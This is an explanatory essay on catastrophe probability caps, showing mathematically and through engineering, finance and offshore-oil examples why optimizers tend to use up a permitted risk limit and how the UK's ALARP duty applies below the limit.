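# Why Catastrophe Probability Caps Get Used Up, and Whether the UK's ALARP Duty Prevents It

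## What a catastrophe probability cap is

A probability cap is a rule that forbids any option whose probability of catastrophe exceeds a stated number. Regulators in several dangerous industries use such rules. In American aviation, for example, failures that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. That figure comes from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which examines how other industries set such limits and whether AI developers could do the same. The paper calls the cap a "risk threshold"; others call it a "risk limit" or "risk tolerance". Philosophers know the rule as one way to handle a wrong that is never permitted but can't be ruled out entirely, and applied mathematicians know it as a chance constraint.

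A cap forbids a decision-maker from exceeding a set probability of catastrophe. It does not specify how much risk to take below that limit, so someone who profits from risk may have reason to go all the way up to it.

### The mathematical form

Let x stand for an option, B(x) for its benefit and α for the cap. A decision-maker under a probability cap solves this problem:

maximise B(x) subject to P(catastrophe | x) ≤ α

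If the cap α is 0.0001, it rules out any option with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, and the decision-maker picks the most beneficial remaining option.

The method dates from the 1950s, and *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) gave an early account of it under that name. The original problem came from Standard Oil of New Jersey, which had to schedule the manufacture, storage and distribution of heating oil without knowing how cold the winter would be. Its policy was to meet all demand. According to *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972), the first model treated the weather as an opponent in a game and planned for the worst it could do. This fitted badly because weather has no malice or foresight. The company also could not meet all demand in every possible winter. Some cold spells would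 have exhausted its resources, and a few already had. The planners wanted a rule that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time".

*Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)* (Geng and Xie, 2019) states the cap in an equivalent form, as a minimum probability of meeting all the requirements. The planner minimises a cost subject to P(f(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε, where ξ collects everything uncertain, f ≤ 0 means that all the requirements hold, and ε corresponds to α. *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection* (Arzac, 1974) applies the cap to an investor, who maximises expected wealth while keeping the probability of "ruin", meaning wealth below some survival level, at or below α.

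In all of these versions, the decision-maker maximizes benefit while keeping the probability of catastrophe within the cap. How bad a catastrophe would be matters only in deciding whether it counts as one.

### Why anyone would want a cap

The case for a cap is easiest to see from the problems with its two main rivals: forbidding any act that might cause catastrophe, and forbidding only acts that are certain to cause it. The first gives avoiding catastrophe absolute priority, so that no benefit can justify any chance of it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, calls this zero risk tolerance and finds it absurdly demanding, because almost any action has some nonzero probability of falling under almost any description. For example, if any risk of breaking a promise is wrong, then every act is wrong, since any act might break a promise that one made and forgot. Lee-Stronach,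 in *Morality, Uncertainty*, calls this difficulty the Paralysis Problem. A softer version, which tells people to choose the least risky option available, avoids paralysis but would give up any amount of ordinary good for a reduction in risk too small to measure. The second rival would almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain.

Expected value, the other rival to a cap, weights each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, so catastrophe is one more term in the sum. A large enough benefit can then justify any risk short of certainty, provided the loss is finite. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* notes the uncomfortable consequence that someone who reasons this way must accept some probability of human extinction, though it might be minute, in exchange for a 0.1% rise in global GDP. Stefánsson also points out that people often accept similar trades, for instance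 when they run a small risk of death by crossing a road to pick up a $10 bill. A defender of caps would dispute whether the analogy carries over from one person's death to everyone's.

This example applies the three rules to three invented options. The cap is 1 in 10,000, and a catastrophe counts as a loss of 50,000 units of benefit.

| Option | Benefit | Probability of catastrophe | Expected value | Rule that selects it |
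|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | Absolute priority |
| B | 10 | 1 in 50,000 | 9 | Probability cap |
| C | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | Expected value |

The example favours absolute priority, since real choices seldom include a risk-free option like A. The result also depends on the assumed loss. If the loss from a catastrophe were 200,000 units, C would have an expected value of −100, and maximising expected value would select B, as the cap does. If C's benefit then rose from 100 to 300, maximising expected value would select C again. The cap would still select B, however large C's benefit became.

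The cap's rigidity is its attraction and also the main theoretical complaint against it. Arzac notes that when the cap, α, is fixed, no gain in expected wealth can compensate for even a slight rise in the probability of ruin above it. If the cap is 1 in 10,000, an option with a 1.01 in 10,000 probability of ruin is rejected in favour of one at 1 in 10,000, even if it offers a thousand times the benefit. This breaks two standard axioms of rational choice, continuity and independence, and Arzac concludes that an investor who accepts those axioms should not use a fixed α. The method's proponents partly conceded the point by allowing that the final choice of α might depend on what a looser cap would gain.

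However, there are reasons to make a public rule rigid that do not apply to an investor choosing alone. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to decide after the fact that whatever risk they have found is acceptable, and that fixing a number beforehand makes this harder. A cap also ties the risk estimate to a decision, so that nobody can commission the estimate and then ignore it. These arguments about institutions do not answer the complaint about axioms, but they may well matter more when the person choosing the risk is not the person who bears it.

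### What a cap has to specify

To apply a rule such as "keep the probability of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000", we first need to define catastrophe. One natural approach, which Stefánsson takes from the philosopher Martin Peterson, is to count an outcome as catastrophic if its value is at or below some threshold. If the threshold is a thousand deaths, a disaster that kills 999 people does not count towards the cap, and one that kills a thousand counts exactly as much as one that kills everybody.

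Where several kinds of disaster are possible, the rule can cap the probability of each one separately (individual chance constraints) or cap the probability that any of them occurs (a joint chance constraint). Geng and Xie explain that separate caps adding up to no more than α guarantee a joint cap of α, because the probability that at least one event happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. American rocket-launch regulation moved from separate caps to a joint one. According to Koessler and colleagues, it once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure) and later replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which is close to the old total of 90 in a million.

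A cap also applies to a set period. Aviation limits are set per flight-hour and nuclear limits per reactor-year, and the numbers are hard to interpret until they are converted. At exactly one in a billion per flight-hour, an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year has a 3 in a million chance of such a failure each year. For a fleet of 10,000 such airliners, the yearly chance is about 3%. A short period can also exclude the harm the cap is meant to limit. Koessler and colleagues consider a twelve-month period for AI because it fits the business year, but note that developing a biological weapon may take several years and would then fall outside it.

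A cap can also apply either to each decision or to the total risk. Small risks add up: a hundred independent decisions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, carry a combined chance of 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100, or about 1 in 100, and a thousand of them carry almost 1 in 10. Huemer regards it as a paradox that two acts can each fall just under the threshold, so that each is permissible whether or not one performs the other, while performing both is forbidden. Stefánsson describes an official who approves chemicals one at a time because each poses a trivial risk, and so approves a set whose risk is not trivial.

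Choosing a different number would not fix the problem. Lee-Stronach proves that no rule which judges each act purely by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities can do four things at once: give a verdict on every act, permit some risks, forbid some uncertain violations, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. One way out is to insist that a particular level of description is the right one. This can look arbitrary as moral philosophy, but a regulator can stipulate the level, such as one plant over one year. Firms then have an incentive to split one large project into two small ones.

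Whoever sets a cap must also decide whose risk it covers and which risk it limits. American nuclear regulators assess individual risk for people within one mile of a plant and societal risk for the population within fifty miles. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), usually assesses risk for a hypothetical person in a fixed relation to the hazard, as its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) explains. If the danger already existed, the cap also needs a baseline, because it may limit either the total risk or only the marginal risk, the amount the new activity adds.

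Finally, applying a cap requires an estimate of P(catastrophe) to compare with α. Geng and Xie stress that computing such probabilities accurately is intractable in general, even when the mathematical model is complete. The usual alternative is simulation, which takes about ten million runs to see a one-in-a-million event ten times. Many risks have no trusted model to simulate. Stefánsson contrasts an asteroid strike, whose probability astronomers can calculate with good confidence, with extinction caused by AI, where experts who offer a number would readily admit that they are guessing. Who makes the estimate matters more when the probability is so uncertain. Koessler and colleagues warn that a cap gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates, and suggest that regulators check the estimates or set rules for how companies produce them. Such rules might require a company to bring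 in more assessors, including some from outside, or to break the risk into a chain of events and ask separate assessors to estimate each one.

### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is the probability that a particular person, or a typical person in a particular position, is harmed, usually expressed as the probability of death within a year. Societal risk is the risk of single events that kill many people, and a cap on individual risk does not control it.

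Suppose each of a site's 1,000 workers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying there in a given year. If the deaths come from unconnected accidents, the site would lose one worker roughly every ten years. Alternatively, the only danger might be an explosion, with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, that would kill all 1,000 at once. Individual risk and the expected number of deaths, 0.1 a year, are the same in both cases. Only a limit on the probability of large accidents distinguishes them. Regulators often express such limits as a curve that gives, for each number N, the highest tolerable frequency of events with N or more deaths. These limits vary far more than limits on individual risk. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable yearly probabilities from 1 in a million down to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

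People seem to regard concentrated deaths as worse. Stefánsson compares the Kaprun train disaster, which killed 155 people and brought two days of national mourning in Austria, with the 552 deaths on Austrian roads in 2010, which few would call a catastrophe. Sometimes there is more to this than a reaction to headlines. Suppose a remote village must choose between losing exactly one of its two doctors and a coin toss that kills both or neither. The expected number of deaths is one either way, but only the coin toss can leave the village without medical care. HSE also gives a more political reason. Its account of "societal concerns", quoted in HSE's *Understanding and responding to societal concerns*, includes accidents with many deaths partly because they could rebound on the institutions responsible for protecting people, such as Parliament or the government of the day.

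### Limits, targets and the space below the cap

A limit is a level that one must not exceed, and a target is a level that one aims for. People can easily confuse the two when a rule contains only one number. Fisheries law separates them unusually carefully. The *1995 Fish Stocks Agreement*, as reproduced by the Centre for International Law, is a treaty on fish that cross or live beyond national waters. Its limit reference points mark the boundary of safe harvesting, and managers must keep the risk of crossing them "very low". Its target reference points describe what managers aim to achieve, and the catch may exceed them in some years but not on average. Managers must also have measures ready to take when a stock approaches a reference point, before it crosses one. The treaty treats the fishing rate that would produce the largest sustainable catch as a minimum standard for the limit, although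 that rate might seem an obvious target.

A bare probability cap limits the chance of catastrophe but sets no target below that limit. Under a cap of 1 in 10,000, an option with a 1 in 11,000 chance of catastrophe and one with a 1 in 11 million chance are equally permissible, and the choice between them depends only on benefit. In Arzac's version of the problem, a lower probability of ruin matters only as a tie-breaker between portfolios under the cap that offer the same expected wealth. The field's vocabulary reflects this too, as Geng and Xie call a solution "conservative" if its risk is far below the permitted level and use the same word for one that costs far more than the best available.

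Some moral theorists would want at least the tie-breaker on principle. One of Lee-Stronach's conditions for an adequate theory is that when two acts are otherwise equally good, only the less wrongful one is permissible. A bare cap fails even this condition, which is weak because it stops applying once the riskier act is slightly more beneficial.

British safety law goes much further, because its duty to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) still applies after a risk has fallen below the limit. Whoever creates the risk must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be, in HSE's phrase, "grossly disproportionate" to the reduction in risk it would bring.

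## Why an optimizer uses up a cap

When a probability cap is the only restraint on risk and extra risk still brings extra benefit, the best permitted option has a risk exactly at the cap. Risk-filling means choosing such an option because nothing rewards staying below the cap. The result follows from a few lines of mathematics, which also show when it fails.

### The derivation

Several designs may carry the same probability of catastrophe, p, and someone who wants the most benefit would consider only the best of them. So let B(p) be the greatest benefit available at risk p. The decision-maker may also bear part of the loss if catastrophe happens. If that part is D, the expected private loss is Dp, and the problem becomes:

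maximise B(p) − Dp subject to p ≤ α

The usual tool is a Lagrangian, a single expression that combines the objective with the constraint. It charges a price, λ, for each unit of risk above the cap:

L(p, λ) = B(p) − Dp − λ(p − α)

Suppose that benefit rises smoothly with risk, but more slowly as the risk grows. The best permitted choice then satisfies these conditions:

- B′(p) − D = λ, where B′(p) is the rate at which benefit rises with risk
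- p ≤ α and λ ≥ 0
- λ(p − α) = 0, so the price is zero unless the risk is exactly at the cap

If λ is zero, then B′(p) = D, and the decision-maker stops where the benefit of a little more risk equals the expected loss it adds, as they would without a cap. If that point lies above α, the cap rules it out, and the only remaining solution is p = α, with λ = B′(α) − D.

The cap is then a binding constraint, meaning that the decision-maker would take more risk without it. A cap binds if benefit, net of the private loss, is still rising with risk at the cap, α, and the decision-maker then chooses exactly α. Anyone slightly below the cap could take a little more risk, still comply, and gain something, so the lower risk can't have been the best choice.

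Economists call λ the shadow price of the cap, meaning the extra benefit the decision-maker would gain if the cap were one unit looser. The first condition can also be written as B′(p) = D + λ, so a decision-maker under a binding cap chooses as if there were no cap and the private loss were larger by λ.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer gains 1,000√p from accepting a probability p of catastrophe, and bears 2,000 of the loss if catastrophe happens. The numbers are invented, and a 1% probability means p = 0.01.

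Without regulation, the developer maximises 1000√p − 2000p. The slope is 500/√p − 2000, which is zero when √p = 0.25, so the developer picks p = 6.25%. The benefit is 250 and the expected private loss is 125.

Now a regulator sets a cap of 1%. At that risk the developer's net benefit is still rising, with a slope of 500/0.1 − 2000 = 3,000, so the developer picks exactly 1% and gains 100, or 80 after the expected private loss. The shadow price of the cap equals this slope, which is 3,000 per unit of probability, or 30 per percentage point. That rate applies only to small changes in the cap. Raising the cap from 1% to 2% would be worth only about 21 to the developer, because each further bit of risk adds less benefit than the one before.

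Suppose also that a catastrophe would cost society 10,000, and that society values the benefit as the developer does. At the cap, the expected loss is 1% of 10,000, or 100, which equals the benefit, so society runs a 1% chance of catastrophe for no average gain. The cap still does a lot of good, since the developer's unrestricted choice would leave society with an expected net loss of 375.

| Cap | Risk chosen | Benefit | Net of developer's expected loss | Net of society's expected loss | Shadow price per percentage point |
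|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25% | 250 | 125 | −375 | 0 |
| 4% | 4% | 200 | 120 | −200 | 5 |
| 1% | 1% | 100 | 80 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.25% | 0.25% | 50 | 45 | 25 | 80 |

Society would do best at a risk of 0.25%. A regulator who knew the benefit curve and the full loss could set the cap there, and risk-filling would then do no harm. Under a looser cap, which a regulator might set as an outer boundary or by guessing, the developer takes more risk than is best for society. The shadow price also rises as the cap tightens, so a developer under a stricter cap has more to gain from lobbying against it or finding an assessor who produces lower estimates.

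Under the second meaning of λ, the 1% cap has the same effect as raising the developer's share of the loss from 2,000 to 5,000, which is still only half of what society would lose.

A binding cap also leads an optimizer to turn safety improvements into performance. Suppose a new safeguard halves the risk of every design. The developer could keep the old design and run a risk of 0.5%, but it gains more by moving to a more ambitious design that brings the risk back to 1% and raises the benefit from 100 to 141. Bourlès and Deroïan (2025) find a related effect in a model of financial institutions that own shares in one another and aim at fixed probabilities of default. As the network becomes more integrated, the institutions take more risk and earn higher expected returns, and creditors face larger expected shortfalls.

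The same mathematics appears in planning software for spacecraft. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) simulates a landing on real Martian terrain, with rocks and steep slopes to avoid. The algorithm minimised the rover's expected drive to its scientific targets, subject to a cap on the probability of a failed landing. With a cap of 1%, its plan had a 0.990% risk of failure and an expected drive of 637.8 metres. When the cap was 0.1%, it targeted a different site, where the risk was 0.016% and the expected drive 644.8 metres.

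Under the looser cap, the algorithm accepted about sixty times the risk of losing the lander to save seven metres of driving. In that run λ was 725 metres, so the algorithm chose as if a failed landing were no worse than 725 metres of extra driving. Any mission team would consider losing a rover worse than that, but the team's judgment enters the calculation only through the cap, and on this terrain a 1% cap implies a λ of 725 metres.

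### When the choice stops short of the cap

Risk-filling happens only if the benefit, net of the private loss, is still rising at α. If the decision-maker bears enough of the loss, the net benefit has stopped rising by that point. In the worked example, a developer that bore a loss of 5,000 would choose a 1% risk without any rule, and one that bore the full 10,000 would choose 0.25%, so a 1% cap wouldn't affect its choice. Concern for other people has the same effect, since a developer that counts strangers' losses as its own has a larger D. Legal liability can also raise D, but a company can't pay out more than it owns, which may be a small fraction of the harm from the largest catastrophes.

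Benefit may also stop rising before risk reaches the cap. If customers would pay nothing for the extra performance available above a risk of 0.4%, the developer would stop at 0.4%. Ono and colleagues' algorithm checks for such cases first. It solves the problem with no penalty for failure, and if the resulting plan satisfies the cap, it returns that plan and stops.

A third exception occurs when there are few options and large gaps between them. This explains the result under the 0.1% cap on Mars, where the algorithm used less than a sixth of the permitted risk. As the penalty for failure rose, the best aiming point jumped from one site to the other, and no penalty produced a risk close to 0.1%. Ono and colleagues calculate that a better search could have shortened the drive by at most 0.67 metres. Under a cap of 0.01%, the aiming point could again shift gradually, and the risk was 0.0094%,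 almost at the limit.

The same algorithm also leaves smaller gaps between the cap and the actual risk, because it adds up the risks at each step of a journey, and the sum can overstate the chance that anything goes wrong. In a path-planning test with a 10% cap, its plan had a calculated risk of 8.70% and failed in 8.05% of simulations.

Finally, a decision-maker who can't control or measure risk exactly may keep a buffer below the cap if accidentally exceeding it has serious consequences for them. Suppose the inspector's reading in the worked example can be off by up to 0.2 percentage points either way, with all errors in that range equally likely. If the developer must pay a fine of 60 for any reading above 1%, it does best by aiming for 0.8%, the highest risk that can never produce such a reading. If the fine were only 50, the developer would do better to raise the risk to 6.25% and pay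 the fine.

The size of this kind of buffer depends on how accurate the measurement is, not on how much harm a catastrophe would do. If an inspector's readings were accurate to within 0.05 percentage points, the developer could aim for a risk of 0.95%, so better measurement would in this case raise the risk.

### Engineers who fill the cap on purpose

In some branches of control engineering, unused risk counts as waste. Iterative risk allocation, which dates from 2008, is a method for finding it and moving it to where it improves performance. Ayton and Levine (2016), in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, an introduction for students at MIT, explain it with a racing car that must reach the finish as fast as possible with at most a 0.1% chance of crashing. The planner divides the drive into time steps and gives each step a share of the 0.1%. A larger share lets the car pass closer to the edge of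 the track. The method then works as follows:

1. Give every step an equal share and find the fastest path.
2. Compare each step's share with the risk that the path really takes there. A step that uses its whole share is "active", and one with some left over is "inactive".
3. Take part of the unused risk from the inactive steps and divide it among the active ones.
4. Find the fastest path again, and repeat until the time stops improving.

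Suppose a cap of 0.1% is split evenly over five steps, so that each is allowed a risk of 0.02%. Four steps are on a straight and use only 0.005% each. The fifth is at a corner and uses its full 0.02%. The true total is 0.04%, well under the cap. If the planner then moves half of the straight's unused allowance, 0.03%, to the corner, the corner is allowed 0.05%. The car cuts the corner more closely, and the true total rises to 0.07%. Further rounds bring it towards 0.1%. Ayton and Levine write that "normally it will be advantageous to use all the risk we are allowed".

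Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020), in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, applied the method to a simulated docking, in which one spacecraft approaches another and must stay within its line of sight. The probability of leaving that region at any point was capped at 3%. With the cap divided into equal shares, the plan had a true risk of 1.23%. Iterative allocation raised it to 2.998%. The paper treats the cap as a target and the lower figure as a fault, because equal allocation "does not even come close to the desired design".

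The method rests on a theorem that the best achievable cost never rises when the permitted risk grows, but the theorem does not establish how far the cost falls. In the docking example, Pilipovsky and Tsiotras report that the cost fell only slightly, even though the risk more than doubled. The problem they solved has no term for weighing the reduction in cost against the added risk.

This is reasonable engineering if whoever set the 3% was indifferent to anything below it. Leaving the line of sight is also a much milder failure than a crash. And moving risk to where it is most useful doesn't have to raise the total, since a planner could use the same idea to hold performance fixed and look for the lowest risk. But researchers mostly develop it to make plans less conservative. *Chance-Constrained Gaussian Mixture Steering to a Terminal Gaussian Distribution* (Kumagai and Oguri, 2024) modifies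 the algorithm for that purpose. Kato, Shima and Kashima (2026) choose the control inputs and the allocation of risk together, and test their method on a hybrid vehicle's powertrain.

### Larger losses under a limit on probability

So far the harm from risk-filling has been limited to the cap, so a 1% cap leads to a 1% risk. The harm can also grow in several other ways. For example, the catastrophes themselves may become worse.

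The best-known demonstration comes from finance, where many firms limit their "value at risk", the loss that a portfolio has only a small probability, α, of exceeding over a given period. Such a limit works like Arzac's cap on ruin, except that a chosen floor for the investor's final wealth replaces the survival level. Basak and Shapiro worked out what an investor who maximises expected utility would do under this limit in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001).

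In their model, investors can in effect buy protection against any particular state of the economy. Protection costs most in the worst states, when money is scarcest. The best strategy under the limit divides the possible states into three groups:

- In good states, the investor behaves much as an unrestricted investor would.
- In moderately bad states, the investor buys enough protection to end up exactly at the floor.
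- In the worst states, the investor buys no such protection. These states have a total probability of exactly α.

The limit restricts only the probability that wealth falls below the floor, not how far it falls, so the cheapest way to comply is to leave wealth unprotected in the states where protection is most expensive. The third group is therefore the same for every investor in the model, whatever their wealth or attitude to risk.

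The investor funds the protection in the middle group partly by accepting lower wealth in the worst states. In Basak and Shapiro's example, an investor starts with wealth of 1 and has a floor of 0.9 and an α of 1%. Their formula implies that this investor's final wealth drops abruptly from 0.90 to about 0.40 at the edge of the worst 1% of states, where an unrestricted investor would have about 0.45. They prove, under standard assumptions about preferences and markets, that expected losses in the worst states are at least as large with the limit as without it.

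The same reasoning applies to physical hazards. Suppose a plant has two possible accidents, each with a yearly probability of 1%. One would kill a thousand people and cost 1 million to prevent, and the other would kill a million people and cost 10 million to prevent. If a rule caps the total yearly probability of accidents that kill a thousand or more people at 1%, the operator complies most cheaply by preventing the smaller accident. Expected deaths then fall only from 10,010 a year to 10,000.

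Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected size of losses instead of their probability. An investor under that rule still suffers losses in the worst states, but buys partial protection against them and ends up better off there than an unrestricted investor. The investor still uses the whole limit whenever it binds, but unlike with a probability limit, larger losses use up more of it.

*Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* disputes the finding about value at risk. It argues that earlier models apply the limit unrealistically, because in practice firms recalculate it repeatedly as the portfolio changes. When a model includes this recalculation, a trader under the limit always takes less risk than an unrestricted one, and extreme losses become less likely. This objection is serious for trading desks, but weaker where a decision-maker must satisfy the cap once, before an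 irreversible step, and can't adjust afterwards. Approving a dam's design is closer to that case than managing a portfolio is.

### Selecting designs whose risk is underestimated

Even if risk estimates are right on average, the designs that pass a cap may be riskier than estimated, because a design is more likely to pass if its risk is underestimated.

Suppose every available design has a true risk of 2%, and the assessment method is equally likely to estimate it at 1% or 4%. Under a 1% cap, each design has a 50% chance of passing, and every design that passes has twice the permitted risk. Without cheating, a developer that submits five designs whose assessment errors are independent has a 97% chance that at least one will pass.

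The problem gets worse when the developer can choose among designs with different true risks. With the same factor-of-two error, two designs estimated at 1% could have true risks of 0.5% and 2%, because the assessor overestimated one and underestimated the other. If benefit follows the curve in the worked example, the safer design offers a benefit of 71 and the riskier one 141. The developer picks the riskier one because it offers more benefit and looks equally safe, even without knowing that its risk was underestimated. Society's expected net benefit, which was zero at a true risk of 1%, becomes −59.

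A regulator who knew the size of the error could correct for it by passing only designs with estimates of 0.5% or less, so that no accepted design had a true risk above 1%. But the size of the error is often unknown too. Renganathan, Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, warn that engineers often assume a normal distribution (the bell curve) because it makes the problem tractable, and that this can cause them to severely miscalculate risk.

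Their method shows how much the assumed distribution can matter. To keep the chance of crossing a boundary at 1%, a planner who assumes a normal distribution must stay 2.33 standard deviations away from it. A planner who knows only the mean and variance, and wants a guarantee for every distribution that shares them, must stay √((1 − 0.01)/0.01), or about 9.95, standard deviations away. A plan that keeps only the smaller distance could have a true risk of up to 15.6% in the worst case, though most real distributions would give a much lower risk. But a planner who has used up the cap has no spare margin that might absorb a moderate error.

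### When the safety argument itself is wrong

Some errors lie outside the estimate altogether, because the argument that produced it is unsound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk assessment gives the probability of catastrophe on the condition that its own argument holds. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The probability that matters is then:

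P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A risk assessment gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe X if its argument A is sound. Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the overall probability. The overall probability is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from that possibility.

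The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also cite studies of hospitals, where roughly 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Physicists make serious errors too. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out the contribution of lithium-7.

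Their main case is particle accelerators. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people worried that it might create "strange matter" that could convert the whole Earth. An influential analysis put the probability below 2 in a billion per year of operation, because cosmic rays have long produced similar collisions without visible disaster. The argument had about thirty steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

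The argument had a flaw. If accelerator-like collisions destroyed planets, nobody would be left on the destroyed ones to notice, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected argument put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. So experts can overlook a flaw in an important safety argument, but this case doesn't show that the risk was higher than they had thought.

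A probability alone gives little indication of how robust the argument behind it is. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. By Ord and colleagues' reasoning, such a figure adds almost nothing to the total probability of disaster, which depends on how likely the argument is to be wrong and how likely a disaster would be if it were.

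"Probing the Improbable" also works backwards from a limit on expected deaths. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, then the probability that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the probability of disaster if it is flawed, must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. The paper finds no good basis for such confidence and concludes that the safety report should not have been the final word.

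One objection is that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the estimate as raise it. Ord and colleagues reply that when the estimate is extremely small, almost any alternative value is higher. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, including theirs. They accept this and calculate that even if there were a 90% chance that reports should be taken at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would still rise to about one in ten million.

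Using several independent arguments is also a practical remedy, because one can hold if another fails. The main analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider gives three. The first is that any black holes produced there would evaporate. The second is that stable ones would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, which they would have to do to be dangerous here yet harmless when cosmic rays produce them. The third is that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still observe.

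The possibility of a flawed safety argument matters more for smaller caps. With Ord and colleagues' illustrative figures, it adds one in a million to the total risk, which is a thousand times a cap of one in a billion but negligible next to a cap of 1%. Larger caps are vulnerable only if the argument is much weaker. If a developer's safety argument had a 10% chance of being unsound, and the probability of catastrophe would then be 10%, a risk that the developer estimated at 1% would really be 1.9%. Those figures don't seem far-fetched for a new technology with no track record.

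### Many releases, each within the cap

Suppose a 1% cap applies to each product separately, and a developer releases twenty products, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 18.2%. It would be the same if five developers released four such products each. A new developer that obeys the cap still raises the overall chance of a catastrophe.

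Risk-filling makes the combined risk as high as the rule permits, because every release goes up to the cap. If developers chose risks scattered between zero and the cap, the total would be lower, and a regulator might reasonably have expected that when setting the cap. To keep the combined risk of twenty releases at 1%, the cap on each would have to be about 0.05%. On the benefit curve in the worked example, that would cut the benefit of each release from 100 to 22, so every developer would have a strong reason to oppose the lower cap.

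The 18.2% figure assumes that the releases fail independently. The total would stay at 1% if one shared hidden flaw meant that either all of them or none of them would cause a catastrophe, and it would be 20% if no two could fail together. Successive products from the same industry probably share some flaws, which would put the total somewhat below 18.2%. But releases assessed by the same methods can also be misjudged in the same way. If, because of an error like the one described above, every release was assessed at 1% but had a true risk of 2%, and failures were otherwise independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in twenty releases would be 33%.

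A regulator could instead cap the total risk from all developers and divide it among them, as a planner divides its cap among the steps of a race. Equal shares would allow some developers more risk than they needed, leaving the total below the cap. If developers could trade their shares, these would go to whoever gained most from them, and the total would rise back to the cap.

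## Do people and machines fill the risk they are allowed?

A direct test of risk-filling would measure the risk, compare it with the cap, then change the cap and see whether the risk changed with it. Few real cases allow all these steps. A risk just below the cap is weak evidence by itself, since the regulator may have set the cap at a level the industry had already reached. Nor does a risk far below the cap refute the theory, under which risk rises to the cap only where the cap binds. Most available cases also involve milder harms than catastrophe, such as overfishing or air pollution, but the same reasoning applies to any limit on a harmful by-product of a profitable activity.

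### Norwegian offshore oil

Since 1991, Norway has required oil companies to set upper limits on their own risk, known as risk acceptance criteria, and to compare their risk analyses with these limits. The offshore safety regulator, Havtil, requires limits for the risk to people on an installation, the loss of its main safety functions (such as escape routes), acute pollution and harm to third parties.

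Nearly all operators chose the same limit for their workers. Vinnem (2021), in *Bør Petroleumstilsynet endre sine krav til toleransegrenser for risiko?*, a review of whether the regulator should change its requirements, gives it as an average of fewer than 10 deaths per 100 million hours spent on board, on or off duty. People spent about 55.5 million hours on production installations in 2020, so the limit would have allowed five or six deaths that year. (Vinnem converts it to one death every two years, but that would match a limit of 1, not 10.)

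The actual record is much better. Production installations had two fatal accidents in the twenty years to 2020. Accident records can miss rare disasters, so Vinnem also cites a prediction that includes them: slightly more than 1 death per 100 million hours, or roughly a tenth of the limit. By Vinnem's estimate, the risk fell almost tenfold while the companies left their limits unchanged for more than 20 years.

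So the companies did not fill their limits, which were too loose to constrain them. In *Bruk av risikoakseptkriterier*, an evaluation the regulator commissioned, Abrahamsen, Aven and colleagues (2020) argue that it is rational for a company to choose a weak limit, because a stricter one would restrict its designs before it knew what the restriction would cost. They find few or no examples of operators tightening their limits over time. In the earlier worked example, a developer that could set its own cap would likewise choose 6.25% or higher, where the shadow price is zero.

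*Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* (Abrahamsen and Aven, 2012) had already used expected utility theory to argue that limits set by industry would not in general serve society. An accident also harms people outside the company, so the company has too little reason to prevent it. The paper did not measure what companies did, but the unchanged limits fit its argument well.

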